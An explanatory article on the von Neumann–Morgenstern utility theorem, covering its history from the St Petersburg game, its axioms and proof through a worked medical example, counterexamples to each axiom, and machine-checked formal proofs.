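# The von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility Theorem and Its Misuse in Modelling Human Values

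## Preferences, gambles and utility before the theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory about choices whose outcomes depend on chance. If a person's preferences between gambles obey a few conditions, called axioms, then one can give every possible outcome a number, its utility, so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. The theorem comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Economists, health researchers and philosophers have since used it to model what people value. They have also misused it, for instance by treating utilities as amounts of happiness, or by adding up different people's utilities as if everyone shared one scale.

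### A patient's choice

A patient has severe chronic pain. A surgeon offers her an operation that restores nine patients in ten to full health and kills the others. If she declines, her pain will stay the same for the rest of her life.

She faces three possible outcomes: full health, chronic pain and death. An outcome is a complete description of one way things may turn out, covering everything the person cares about, so "chronic pain" means a whole life with the pain, including its effects on her work and family. A lottery is a list of outcomes, each with a known probability, and the probabilities sum to one. The operation is a lottery with a 0.9 probability of full health and a 0.1 probability of death. Declining it is also a lottery, with a probability of 1 of chronic pain.

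Her preference relation is her ranking of such lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes "at least as good as" as the basic notion and defines strict preference and indifference from it. She strictly prefers the operation if she finds it at least as good as declining but does not find declining at least as good as the operation. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. Suppose she would take the operation at a 90% chance of recovery and refuse it at 80%. There may be a chance in between at which she is indifferent, and much of the later theory depends on finding it.

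Preference here need not mean choice. Many economists treat a person's preferences as only a record of what she chooses or would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. For example, a patient may sign a consent form because her family wore her down, even though she would prefer not to.

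The probabilities in a lottery must be known. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases where the decision maker knows the objective probabilities, as the patient does if the hospital has records of thousands of similar operations. They use "uncertainty" for cases where she has no such figures. She may still judge that a new procedure has a 0.9 chance of going well, but that number is her own degree of belief. Thoma's *Decision Theory* notes that some writers also use "ignorance" for cases where a person cannot assign any probabilities, and "ambiguity" where she can assign them to some events but not others. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem belongs to the theory of risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as long-run frequencies, and the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty ten years later.

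### The St Petersburg game

The oldest rule for comparing gambles with money prizes is to compare their expected values, calculated by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens, who published the first treatise on the subject in 1657, imagined a person hiding three shillings in one hand and seven in the other. The chance to pick a hand is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings. Moscati reports in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that most scholars in the field accepted this rule between 1660 and 1710.

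One of them, Nicolaus Bernoulli, then found a game for which Huygens's rule fails. His 1713 version used a die, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified it to a coin. Peter tosses the coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. (Modern textbooks usually start at two.) Heads comes first on toss *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value. Because the number of tosses has no upper limit, the sum ½ + ½ + ½ + … grows without limit, and the rule implies that Paul should pay any price to play. Yet he has an even chance of winning a single ducat and three chances in four of winning no more than two, and Nicolaus remarked that any reasonable man would gladly sell the opportunity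 for twenty.

Nicolaus thought that sensible people treat very small probabilities as if they were zero. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli focused on the prizes instead. His answer appeared in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name, and was translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). It begins with a very poor man who holds a ticket with an even chance of twenty thousand ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is ten thousand, but the man would not be foolish to sell it for nine thousand, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both judgements can be right only if the value of a gamble depends on more than its prizes and odds.

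So Bernoulli replaced the money with its utility to the person who receives it, and assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. In symbols, a gain *dx* on a fortune *x* adds *dy* = *b dx/x*, where *b* is a constant. Summing these small steps gives a logarithm: moving from a fortune *a* to a fortune *x* adds *b* log(*x/a*). Every doubling of a fortune then adds the same utility, whether from 100 ducats to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. One values a gamble by its mean utility, today's expected utility:

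EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

where *p* stands for the probability of each outcome *x* and *u* for its utility. On this rule a man with 100 ducats should value the poor man's ticket at about 1,318 ducats, and a man with 100,000 at about 9,545.

The St Petersburg game is easiest to work out if we assume that Paul owns nothing and that utility is the base-2 logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of his wealth adds one to his utility.

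| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize in ducats | Probability × prize | Utility of prize | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/8 |

The entries in the fourth column never shrink, but those in the last column do, and their infinite sum is exactly 1. Two ducats have a utility of 1, so the game is worth two ducats to Paul. Its value to him rises with his fortune, to about three ducats if he owns ten, four if he owns a hundred and six if he owns a thousand.

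The same rule explains why people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant has goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. His expected loss is 500 rubles, and the insurer charges 800. If he considered only expected value, he should always refuse. With logarithmic utility, he should insure if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles should sell him the policy.

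Bernoulli left his choice of the logarithm without a foundation. Cramer had proposed the square root of the prize ten years earlier, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats, and nothing in either man's argument settles which curve is right. Bernoulli also mentions a rich prisoner who owns two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom; a gain of that size may mean more to him than to a poorer man outside. A flattening curve doesn't permanently solve the problem either. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that raising the prizes restores it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains. With base-2 logarithms and a penniless Paul, prizes of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 ducats have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each toss again adds a constant amount to the expected utility.

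The other gap was that Bernoulli didn't justify averaging the utilities. Even if they measured satisfaction perfectly, a person could have reason to care about the worst case or the spread as well as the mean. Bernoulli took the rule from the older theory of expected value and replaced money with utility. The patient's case shows both gaps, since full health and death have no price in ducats from which to calculate utilities. Someone has to find the numbers another way and then explain why she should average them.

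### Rankings and measurements

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used temperature to explain what kind of numbers averaging needs. Before thermometers, people could say only that one body felt warmer than another. They could have recorded this order on an ordinal scale, where any numbers in the right order work equally well. Cold, tepid and hot water could be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 500.

Thermometers brought a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of the gaps carry information too. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but on both scales the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C (the three readings are 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit). Ratios differ between the scales, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. To convert from one scale to the other, we multiply by a positive number and add a constant (*F* = 1.8*C* + 32), which mathematicians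 call a positive affine transformation.

An average of utilities is meaningful only if the utilities are cardinal rather than merely ordinal. Suppose we know only that the patient ranks full health above chronic pain and chronic pain above death. The utilities 10, 8 and 0 represent this ranking and give the operation an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is higher than the 8 for living with the pain. But 10, 9.5 and 0 represent the same ranking, and with these numbers declining the operation has the higher expected utility. With ordinal utilities, the answer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Changing from one cardinal scale to another never affects which option has the higher expected utility, because it changes every average in the same way as the individual utilities.

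Economists nevertheless gave up on cardinal utility in the 1930s. Bernoulli's theory had reached economics only in the 1870s, and Moscati finds that most economists accepted it, with reservations, until the 1910s. Support weakened as economists discovered that the theory of consumer demand did not need cardinal utility. If a shopper faces fixed prices and no gambles, her ranking of the baskets she can afford is enough to determine what she buys. Vilfredo Pareto began this work around 1900, and John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen carried it through in the 1930s with indifference curves, each of which joins baskets that the shopper likes equally. The theory did not need to measure how much more she liked one basket than another, and nobody knew how to observe that anyway. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, a partisan text of the Austrian school of economics, argues bluntly that satisfaction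 has no unit and that a choice shows only that a person prefers one thing to another.

Popular histories often describe the shift to ordinal utility as the overthrow of an older cardinal doctrine. Moscati's *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* argues that the modern concept of cardinal utility came out of the ordinal movement, from a debate Pareto started about whether people can rank changes from one basket to another. That debate became heated between 1934 and 1938. On either account, the shift undermined the theory of gambles, because averages of utilities are meaningless if the differences between utilities are. By the early 1940s, few economists still defended Bernoulli's rule.

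### What von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted

Von Neumann and Morgenstern mainly studied games, meaning any situation where the result for each person also depends on what the others do. In many games, a player whose moves the opponent can foresee will lose, so the best plan is to choose moves at random. In matching pennies, the simplest case, each player secretly picks heads or tails. One wins if the picks match and the other wins if they differ, so each does best to pick at random. A player who does this faces a lottery over results even if the rules involve no chance. To say which plan is best, the theory must put a value on lotteries, and Mongin (1997) observes in *Expected Utility Theory* that von Neumann and Morgenstern chose expected utility as a mathematically convenient way to do this. Economists had rarely made explicit expected-utility calculations before.

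Von Neumann and Morgenstern had little interest in utility as a topic. They called their standpoint on it "mainly opportunistic", and for most of the book they assumed that everybody wants money and that the amount of money is identical with the satisfaction it brings. But they expected economists to object to numerical utility as a step backwards, and the theorem originated in their reply.

Pareto had already seen that utility becomes cardinal if a person can say when two differences in utility are equal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rejected that route because they saw no reproducible observation behind such a statement. Like the ordinalists, they asked only for preferences, but they included preferences over gambles as well as sure things. For example, suppose a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to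 hold tea or milk. The ranking of the three drinks does not determine the choice, so the choice gives new information about where coffee lies between tea and milk. Offers at other odds narrow the position down further. They argued that anyone who already grants the ordinalists a complete ranking of sure things concedes very little more by extending it to gambles. The axioms state what this extension involves, and the theorem derives numerical utilities from them.

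Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes the irony that cardinal utility came back almost as soon as economists had got rid of it. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out that most economists have stayed wary of it outside the theory of risk, despite von Neumann and Morgenstern's work.

### Describing, prescribing, interpreting

People put expected utility to three different uses, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

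A descriptive theory predicts or explains what people do. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will accept the operation at a given survival rate needs a descriptive theory, which it can test by checking whether patients behave as predicted.

A prescriptive theory is used to advise people on what it would be rational to do, or to judge what they have done. The patient may agree that the operation is the better option and still lose her nerve on the day, but that would not refute the theory. The theory requires only that her preferences be consistent with one another, so she can mind pain very little or fear death very much without being irrational. Thoma adds that a sound standard for judging decisions may be a poor method for making them. If most people are bad at working out their expected utilities, they may do better with a rule of thumb, and a choice can meet the standard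 even if nobody calculated anything.

The interpretive use works in the opposite direction, inferring a person's beliefs and desires from their choices. The philosopher Frank Ramsey used expected utility in 1926 to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. In the 1970s, David Lewis and others treated the theory as an exact version of the everyday idea that we act on our beliefs and desires, with probabilities representing the beliefs and utilities the desires. If the patient accepts the operation at a 90% chance of recovery but refuses it at 80%, an interpreter will place chronic pain between 0.8 and 0.9 on her scale from death (0) to full health (1). This use is attractive to people who want to model what a person values. Moscati regards it as debatable because it is not clear that utilities capture desires. The patient's number might reflect how bad the pain is, or how she feels about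 gambling with her life.

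## What the theorem says and how it is proved

The patient has a number for chronic pain only if her preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms. Textbooks today usually list four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Let *L*, *M* and *N* be lotteries. *L* ≽ *M* means that she finds *L* at least as good as *M*, *L* ≻ *M* means that she strictly prefers *L*, and *L* ∼ *M* means that she is indifferent.

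One can also mix lotteries. The mixture *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* gives her *L* with probability *p* and *N* with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose her hospital is short of surgeons and tosses a fair coin to decide whether she gets the operation or goes on living with the pain. The mixture halves the operation's probabilities, giving a 0.45 probability of full health, a 0.05 probability of death and a 0.5 probability of chronic pain. This calculation relies on reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that a coin toss followed by an operation is exactly as good as a single draw with the same final probabilities. (A patient who hates waiting for two verdicts might disagree.)

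### The four axioms

Completeness means that of any two lotteries she prefers one or is indifferent:

*L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*.

"Any two" includes lotteries that no hospital will offer, such as a 1% chance of full health and a 99% chance of death. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, admit that it is sometimes "heroic" to assume that all these lotteries are available to rank.

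Transitivity means that her rankings fit together in a chain:

if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*.

Continuity means that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between:

if *L* ≻ *M* ≻ *N*, then *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ∼ *M* for some *p* between 0 and 1.

If *L* is full health, *M* chronic pain and *N* death, there must be some survival rate at which the patient is indifferent between the operation and the pain. Schmeidler and Wakker use a version with two probabilities instead of one, in which some mixture of *L* and *N* is better than *M* and another is worse. The two versions are equivalent for people who satisfy the remaining axioms.

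Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged:

*L* ≽ *M* exactly when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≽ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*,

for every *N* and every *p* above 0 and up to 1. Suppose the patient prefers the operation to the pain, and the hospital will toss a coin. If it lands tails, she joins a drug trial. If it lands heads, she gets whichever of the operation and the pain she has chosen in advance. According to independence, she should still choose the operation. On tails her choice makes no difference, and on heads she faces the original comparison.

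The patient will never get both the operation and the drug trial, so neither can make the other more or less useful. The independence axiom would make no sense for a basket of goods, because goods can be used together. A shopper may prefer a left shoe to an apple only if the basket also contains the right shoe. Schmeidler and Wakker call independence the most important innovation among the axioms.

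### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and a person who ranks the lotteries over them. Her ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that for any two lotteries

*L* ≽ *M* exactly when EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*).

EU(*L*) is the expected utility of *L*, and *u*(*x*) is the VNM utility of the outcome *x*. The function *u* is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that another function *v* represents the same ranking exactly when *v* = *au* + *b* for some numbers *a* > 0 and *b*.

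The hard part is to get from the axioms to the function. The converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, takes only a few lines. Expected utilities are ordinary numbers, and numbers form a complete and transitive order. If EU(*L*) > EU(*M*) > EU(*N*), then setting

*p* = (EU(*M*) − EU(*N*)) / (EU(*L*) − EU(*N*))

gives a mixture of *L* and *N* with exactly the expected utility of *M*, as continuity requires. For independence, note that the expected utility of a mixture is the average *p*EU(*L*) + (1 − *p*)EU(*N*). Mixing *L* and *M* with the same *N* multiplies both of their expected utilities by *p* and then adds the same amount to each, so their order stays the same.

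The converse implies that a person who violates even one of the four axioms has no VNM utility function. Any such function a modeller assigns to her will therefore get some of her preferences wrong.

### The proof

The proof builds the utility function from the person's preferences. Let *B* be the best outcome, *W* the worst, and [*p*] the lottery that gives *B* with probability *p* and *W* otherwise. For the patient, *B* is full health, *W* is death and [0.9] is the operation.

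First, completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes, possibly with ties. Because there are finitely many outcomes, at least one is best (*B*) and at least one is worst (*W*). (An unlimited range of fortunes has no best outcome, which is one reason proofs for infinite sets take more work.) If the person is indifferent between *B* and *W*, independence makes her indifferent between all lotteries, and we can give every outcome a utility of 0. The rest of the proof assumes that *B* ≻ *W*.

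The next step uses independence to show that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. Suppose the patient, who prefers full health to death, is choosing between operations with a 90% and an 80% chance of recovery. Mixing full health with death at a weight of 0.9 to 0.1 gives the 90% operation, while mixing death with death gives certain death, so by independence she prefers the 90% operation to certain death. The 80% operation can be described as an 8/9 chance of the 90% operation and a 1/9 chance of certain death, because 8/9 × 0.9 = 0.8. The 90% operation can be described as an 8/9 chance of itself and a 1/9 chance of itself. These descriptions differ only in the part with probability 1/9, where one has the 90% operation and the other has death, so by independence she prefers the 90% operation to the 80% one. The same argument works for any two probabilities *p* > *q* if we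 replace 8/9 with *q*/*p*.

Next, by continuity, each outcome *x* between *B* and *W* has an indifference probability, some *p* at which the person is indifferent between *x* and [*p*]. There is only one such *p*. If there were two, transitivity would make her indifferent between the two lotteries, but she prefers the one with the higher probability. This probability is *u*(*x*), so the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

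The version of continuity with two probabilities leads to the same conclusion by a slightly longer argument. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses this version. Let *c* be the lower limit of the survival rates at which the patient prefers the operation to the pain. If she still preferred the operation at *c*, then by continuity she would also prefer some mixture of that operation with death to the pain. That mixture has a survival rate below *c*, so *c* would not be the lower limit. If she instead preferred the pain at *c*, then by continuity she would also prefer it to some mixture of that operation with full health. That mixture has a survival rate above *c*, so again *c* would not be the lower limit. She must therefore be indifferent between the operation and the pain at *c*.

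The argument so far has not used continuity. In *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) add the axiom only when they need an indifference probability. A patient who violates continuity but satisfies the other axioms will therefore still prefer a 90% operation to an 80% one, though it may not be possible to assign the pain a number for her.

Let *L* be any lottery that gives outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. The person finds the lottery [*u*(*x*₁)] exactly as good as *x*₁, so by independence, replacing *x*₁ with [*u*(*x*₁)] produces a lottery exactly as good as *L*. The other outcomes can be replaced in the same way, one at a time. By transitivity, the final lottery is exactly as good as *L*, and its only possible outcomes are *B* and *W*.

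Reduction of compound lotteries turns the result into a single draw. The person can reach *B* by way of *x*₁, with probability *p*₁*u*(*x*₁), or by way of *x*₂, with probability *p*₂*u*(*x*₂), and so on. Her total chance of *B* is

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

which is the expected utility of *L*. So *L* ∼ [EU(*L*)].

The last step is to compare two lotteries, *L* and *M*. *L* is exactly as good as an EU(*L*) chance of the best outcome, and *M* is exactly as good as an EU(*M*) chance. She prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so by transitivity she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

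The proof also justifies averaging utilities, which Bernoulli did without a justification. If utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, the expected utility of a lottery is the probability of the best outcome in a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the person finds equally good. Averaging such probabilities is the ordinary way to calculate the overall chance of something that can happen in several ways.

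### The patient's numbers

Suppose the patient is indifferent between living with the pain and an operation with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. (Health researchers ask this kind of question in surveys and call it a standard gamble.) If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, chronic pain has a utility of 0.85. The surgeon's operation has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is more than 0.85, so the patient prefers it.

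That case hardly needs a theorem, since it follows from the rule that a higher chance of recovery is better. The theorem becomes useful when a lottery has all three outcomes. For example, an experimental drug might cure half of patients, leave 45% with the same pain and kill 5%. To compare it with the surgeon's operation, we can replace the pain with the operation she finds exactly as good. The 45% chance of pain becomes a 0.45 × 0.85 = 38.25% chance of full health and a 0.45 × 0.15 = 6.75% chance of death. The drug is therefore exactly as good as an 88.25% chance of full health and an 11.75% chance of death. Her single judgement about the pain thus implies that she should prefer the drug to the pain, but the surgeon's operation to the drug, even though she may never have compared them.

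### Changing the scale

Like temperatures, VNM utilities allow any positive affine transformation. To see that they allow nothing else, suppose that *v* is another function whose expected values represent the patient's ranking. She is indifferent between *x* and a *u*(*x*) chance of *B*, so the two must have the same expected value under *v*:

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*)*v*(*B*) + (1 − *u*(*x*))*v*(*W*) = (*v*(*B*) − *v*(*W*))*u*(*x*) + *v*(*W*).

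This has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* = *v*(*B*) − *v*(*W*), which is positive because she prefers *B* to *W*. So once we choose the numbers for the best and worst outcomes, her preferences determine all the others.

The table compares a permitted change of scale with one that only keeps the outcomes in order.

| Scale | Full health | Chronic pain | Death | Operation, 90% survive | Operation, 80% survive |
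|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 200*u* − 100 | 100 | 70 | −100 | 80 | 60 |
| *u*² | 1 | 0.7225 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

On the first two scales, the pain has a lower expected utility than the 90% operation and a higher one than the 80% operation. The minus sign in front of death's 100 has no meaning, since we could remove it by adding a constant to every utility. Squaring the utilities keeps full health above pain and pain above death, but it gives the 80% operation a higher expected utility than the pain, which contradicts the patient's preferences.

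It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the uniqueness result that VNM utility is merely ordinal, as Li does in an aside. Li also makes an error when rescaling a traveller's utilities, which are 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives Rome 3.8, not the paper's 3.5. A value of 3.5 would correspond to 0.625 on the original scale. A traveller with that utility for Rome would give it up for a 65% chance of Paris and a 35% chance of the village, but the original traveller would not.

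### What follows about the person

The theorem shows that a function exists whose expected values match the patient's ranking of lotteries, but she need not calculate those values or even know about the function. She may decide by talking to her sister or by imagining each outcome in turn, and she has a VNM utility function as long as the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms.

Other formulas fit her preferences as well as averaging does. Cubing every lottery's expected utility leaves the lotteries in the same order, so the cubes describe her preferences equally well, although they are no longer averages of numbers assigned to the outcomes. The theorem guarantees only that one convenient description of her ranking exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this when they wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing one may legitimately average.

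The proof starts from the patient's preferences and derives 0.85 from them. The theorem therefore does not show that she prefers the operation *because* it has a higher expected utility. That explanation needs a further argument that the number measures something which guides her.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

Each axiom rules out ways of choosing that someone might find reasonable. In each case below, the patient violates one axiom and satisfies the other three, though the completeness case needs a small qualification.

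Suppose she is torn between two views of how bad her pain is, one giving it a utility of 0.85 and the other 0.95. She finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on both views. She will accept an operation with a 97% survival rate and refuse one with an 80% survival rate. At 90%, the operation is better than the pain on one view and worse on the other, so she has no ranking, which violates completeness. She isn't indifferent, because then a small improvement to 91% would make her prefer the operation, and she still has no ranking at 91%. One utility function cannot represent her preferences, because it would rank every pair of lotteries. Continuity in the form stated above also fails, because no operation is exactly as good to her as the pain. A weaker form still holds. If she finds the operation at least as good as the pain at survival rates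 arbitrarily close to some limit, she also does so at the limit. For people who satisfy the other three axioms, the weaker form is equivalent to the original.

To see what transitivity does, suppose she chooses among three treatments by majority vote among three considerations, each with its own utility function.

| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from pain | Drugs | Implant | Exercises |
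| Energy for work | Implant | Exercises | Drugs |
| Avoiding surgery | Exercises | Drugs | Implant |

Drugs beat the implant on relief and on avoiding surgery. The implant beats exercises on relief and on energy. Exercises beat drugs on energy and on avoiding surgery. So she prefers drugs to the implant, the implant to exercises and exercises to drugs. No numbers can represent these preferences, since the utility of drugs would have to be higher than itself. Her preferences are still complete, because for any two options, one is at least as good as the other on at least two of the three considerations. They also satisfy continuity, and they satisfy independence because mixing a third lottery into both options changes none of the three comparisons.

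A patient who puts survival before everything else violates continuity. She always chooses the lottery with the lower probability of death, and considers the chance of full health only to break ties. She prefers full health to pain and pain to death, but she would refuse an operation that restores full health if it killed even one patient in a billion. She refuses it at every survival rate below 100% and strictly prefers it at 100%, so no rate makes her indifferent. If she had a VNM utility function, the utility of pain would have to be higher than the expected utility of the operation at every survival rate below 100%. As the rate approaches 100%, that expected utility approaches the utility of full health, so pain would need a utility at least as high as full health, which contradicts her preference for full health over pain.

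Finally, suppose she dislikes unpredictability and scores each treatment by the average number of pain-free days it gives her per week, minus the variance (the average squared distance from that average). Because every lottery has a score, her preferences are complete and transitive. They are also continuous, since the score changes smoothly with the probabilities. She prefers four pain-free days for certain, which score 4, to none, which scores 0. Now mix each option with an equal chance of no pain-free days. The first becomes an even chance of four days or none, with an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. The second is still no days for certain and scores 0. Her preference has reversed, which violates independence, and she turns down a chance of relief that could not have made her worse off. Independence fails because the variance contains the square of the average, which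 is not an average of numbers assigned to the outcomes.

### The axiom missing from the 1944 book

The first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* contains neither the independence axiom nor a proof of the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added the proof as an appendix to the second edition of 1947, but they still did not include the independence axiom. This confused economists for several years. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker reconstruct what happened from publications, working papers and letters.

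Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms for what they called utilities, which were not yet numbers, rather than for single lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker explain that each of these utilities corresponds to an indifference class, a set of all the lotteries that the person finds equally good. By assuming that these classes can be mixed just as lotteries can, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed independence.

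For the patient, chronic pain and the 85% operation belong to the same class. Suppose we mix this class with certain death in equal parts. If chronic pain represents the class, the result is an even chance of pain or death. If the 85% operation represents it, the result is a 42.5% chance of full health and a 57.5% chance of death. The mixture of the two classes is well defined only if she is indifferent between these results, as independence requires.

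Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the step to adding masses. One can speak of the sum of two masses because replacing an object on the scales with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Physicists have established that by experiment, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding claim about preferences has no such support and that experiments have often contradicted it. They stress that the original mathematics was correct, but a reader could agree to all the listed axioms without noticing the most controversial one.

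Several people noticed at about the same time that expected utility requires independence. The statistician Herman Rubin stated it in a 1949 working paper. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first statements of it in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed to have invented it. That year, the economist Paul Samuelson convinced Savage by letter that a weaker condition, which Savage and Milton Friedman had relied on in 1948, was not enough. Savage in turn persuaded Samuelson that independence was reasonable, at first by describing how a bookmaker could exploit someone who violated it. Samuelson later preferred a different reason, that the outcomes of a lottery are mutually exclusive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made the same remark in 1944.

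It took longer to find where the axiom was implicit in the original system. Norman Dalkey explained this in a little-noticed 1949 paper, and Edmond Malinvaud published the first explanation in a 1952 note. In the preface to their third edition in 1953, von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that their discussion of "natural operations" already covered what mattered in the axiom. Many later authors credited the axiom to Samuelson, perhaps because an editorial note in *Econometrica* had done so.

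Much of the list of axioms in a modern textbook therefore comes from people other than von Neumann and Morgenstern. Fishburn and Wakker trace the most popular version to a 1967 paper by Jensen. In 1953, I. N. Herstein and John Milnor proved the theorem from a weaker independence axiom, which covers only mixtures in equal parts.

### Computer-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that prevents hidden assumptions by accepting a proof only if every step follows from definitions and axioms written out in a formal language. Parsert and Kaliszyk used one called Isabelle to prove the theorem in both directions for finitely many outcomes, and published the first version in 2018. They found that even a simple-looking lemma needed its own proof. It states that if the patient is indifferent between two lotteries, she remains indifferent when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third,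 whether the third lottery comes first or second in the mixture.

Li's 2025 proof uses another proof assistant, Lean 4, and covers the existence and uniqueness of the utility function. Li splits independence into one axiom for strict preference and another for indifference, and proves that the two together are equivalent to the usual single axiom.

The continuity axiom printed in Li's paper is too strong. Like Schmeidler and Wakker's, it uses two probabilities, but it applies whenever *L* ≽ *M* ≽ *N* and *L* ≻ *N*, so *M* may be the same lottery as *L*. If both are full health and *N* is death, the axiom requires some mixture of full health and death to be strictly better than full health, while independence implies that every such mixture is worse. Only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms, and any constant function represents her preferences. Requiring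 *M* to lie strictly between *L* and *N* fixes this.

Checking the steps from the axioms to the utility function with a proof assistant could not have revealed this error, since those steps may be valid. Proving the converse, that expected-utility preferences satisfy the axioms, would have revealed it. The code in Li's paper confirms that these preferences satisfy independence, but the same test would have failed for continuity. Parsert and Kaliszyk derive each of their axioms from expected utility, which shows that none is too strong. Their continuity axiom also allows *M* to be the same as *L*, but it requires only a mixture exactly as good as *M* and permits probabilities of 0 and 1, so when both are full health, the mixture can be full health too.

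## Deciding what counts as an outcome and a probability

The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given, so the modeller has to choose them. A bad choice can make sensible preferences look incoherent. Suppose someone models the patient with only two outcomes, "alive" and "dead". She prefers the surgeon's operation to living with the pain, which in this model means accepting a 0.1 probability of death when she could be certain of staying alive. Expected utilities can match that preference only if "dead" has a higher utility than "alive". But she also prefers living with the pain to certain death, which requires the reverse, so no utility function can match both preferences. Her preferences are sensible, and they seem to conflict only because the list of outcomes leaves out the pain.

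In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss two less obvious cases from the economist Amartya Sen. In the first, a polite guest takes the medium slice of cake from a plate that also holds a small and a large one. When the plate holds only the small and medium slices, he takes the small one. If the outcomes are slices, he prefers medium to small in one case and small to medium in the other, so he has no consistent ranking for a utility function to represent. If the outcomes are "the largest slice on the plate", "the second-largest" and so on, he likes the second-largest best both times. In Sen's other case, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about his house from the second offer, so "tea" covers two different outcomes,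 one that she ranks above staying at home and one that she ranks below it.

### The parent's coin

In both of Sen's cases the options are certain. A person can also care about chance itself, which is harder for the theorem to accommodate. For example, a parent has one car to give to one of her two children. She is indifferent between giving it outright to her son (*S*) or her daughter (*D*), but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem of this form in 1967, about fairness in a whole society, and Mark Machina later wrote about a mother with one treat for her children. The car example comes from *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

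The toss is the mixture ½*S* + ½*D*. Giving the car to the daughter can also be written as a mixture, ½*D* + ½*D*. The two mixtures differ in only one half, which is *S* in the first and *D* in the second, and the parent is indifferent between *S* and *D*. Independence therefore requires her to be indifferent between the toss and giving the car to her daughter, but she isn't.

The conflict remains if the parent slightly favours her daughter but still likes the toss best. Whatever utilities *S* and *D* have, the expected utility of the toss is halfway between them, so it cannot be higher than both. No VNM utility function over these two outcomes can therefore represent her preferences.

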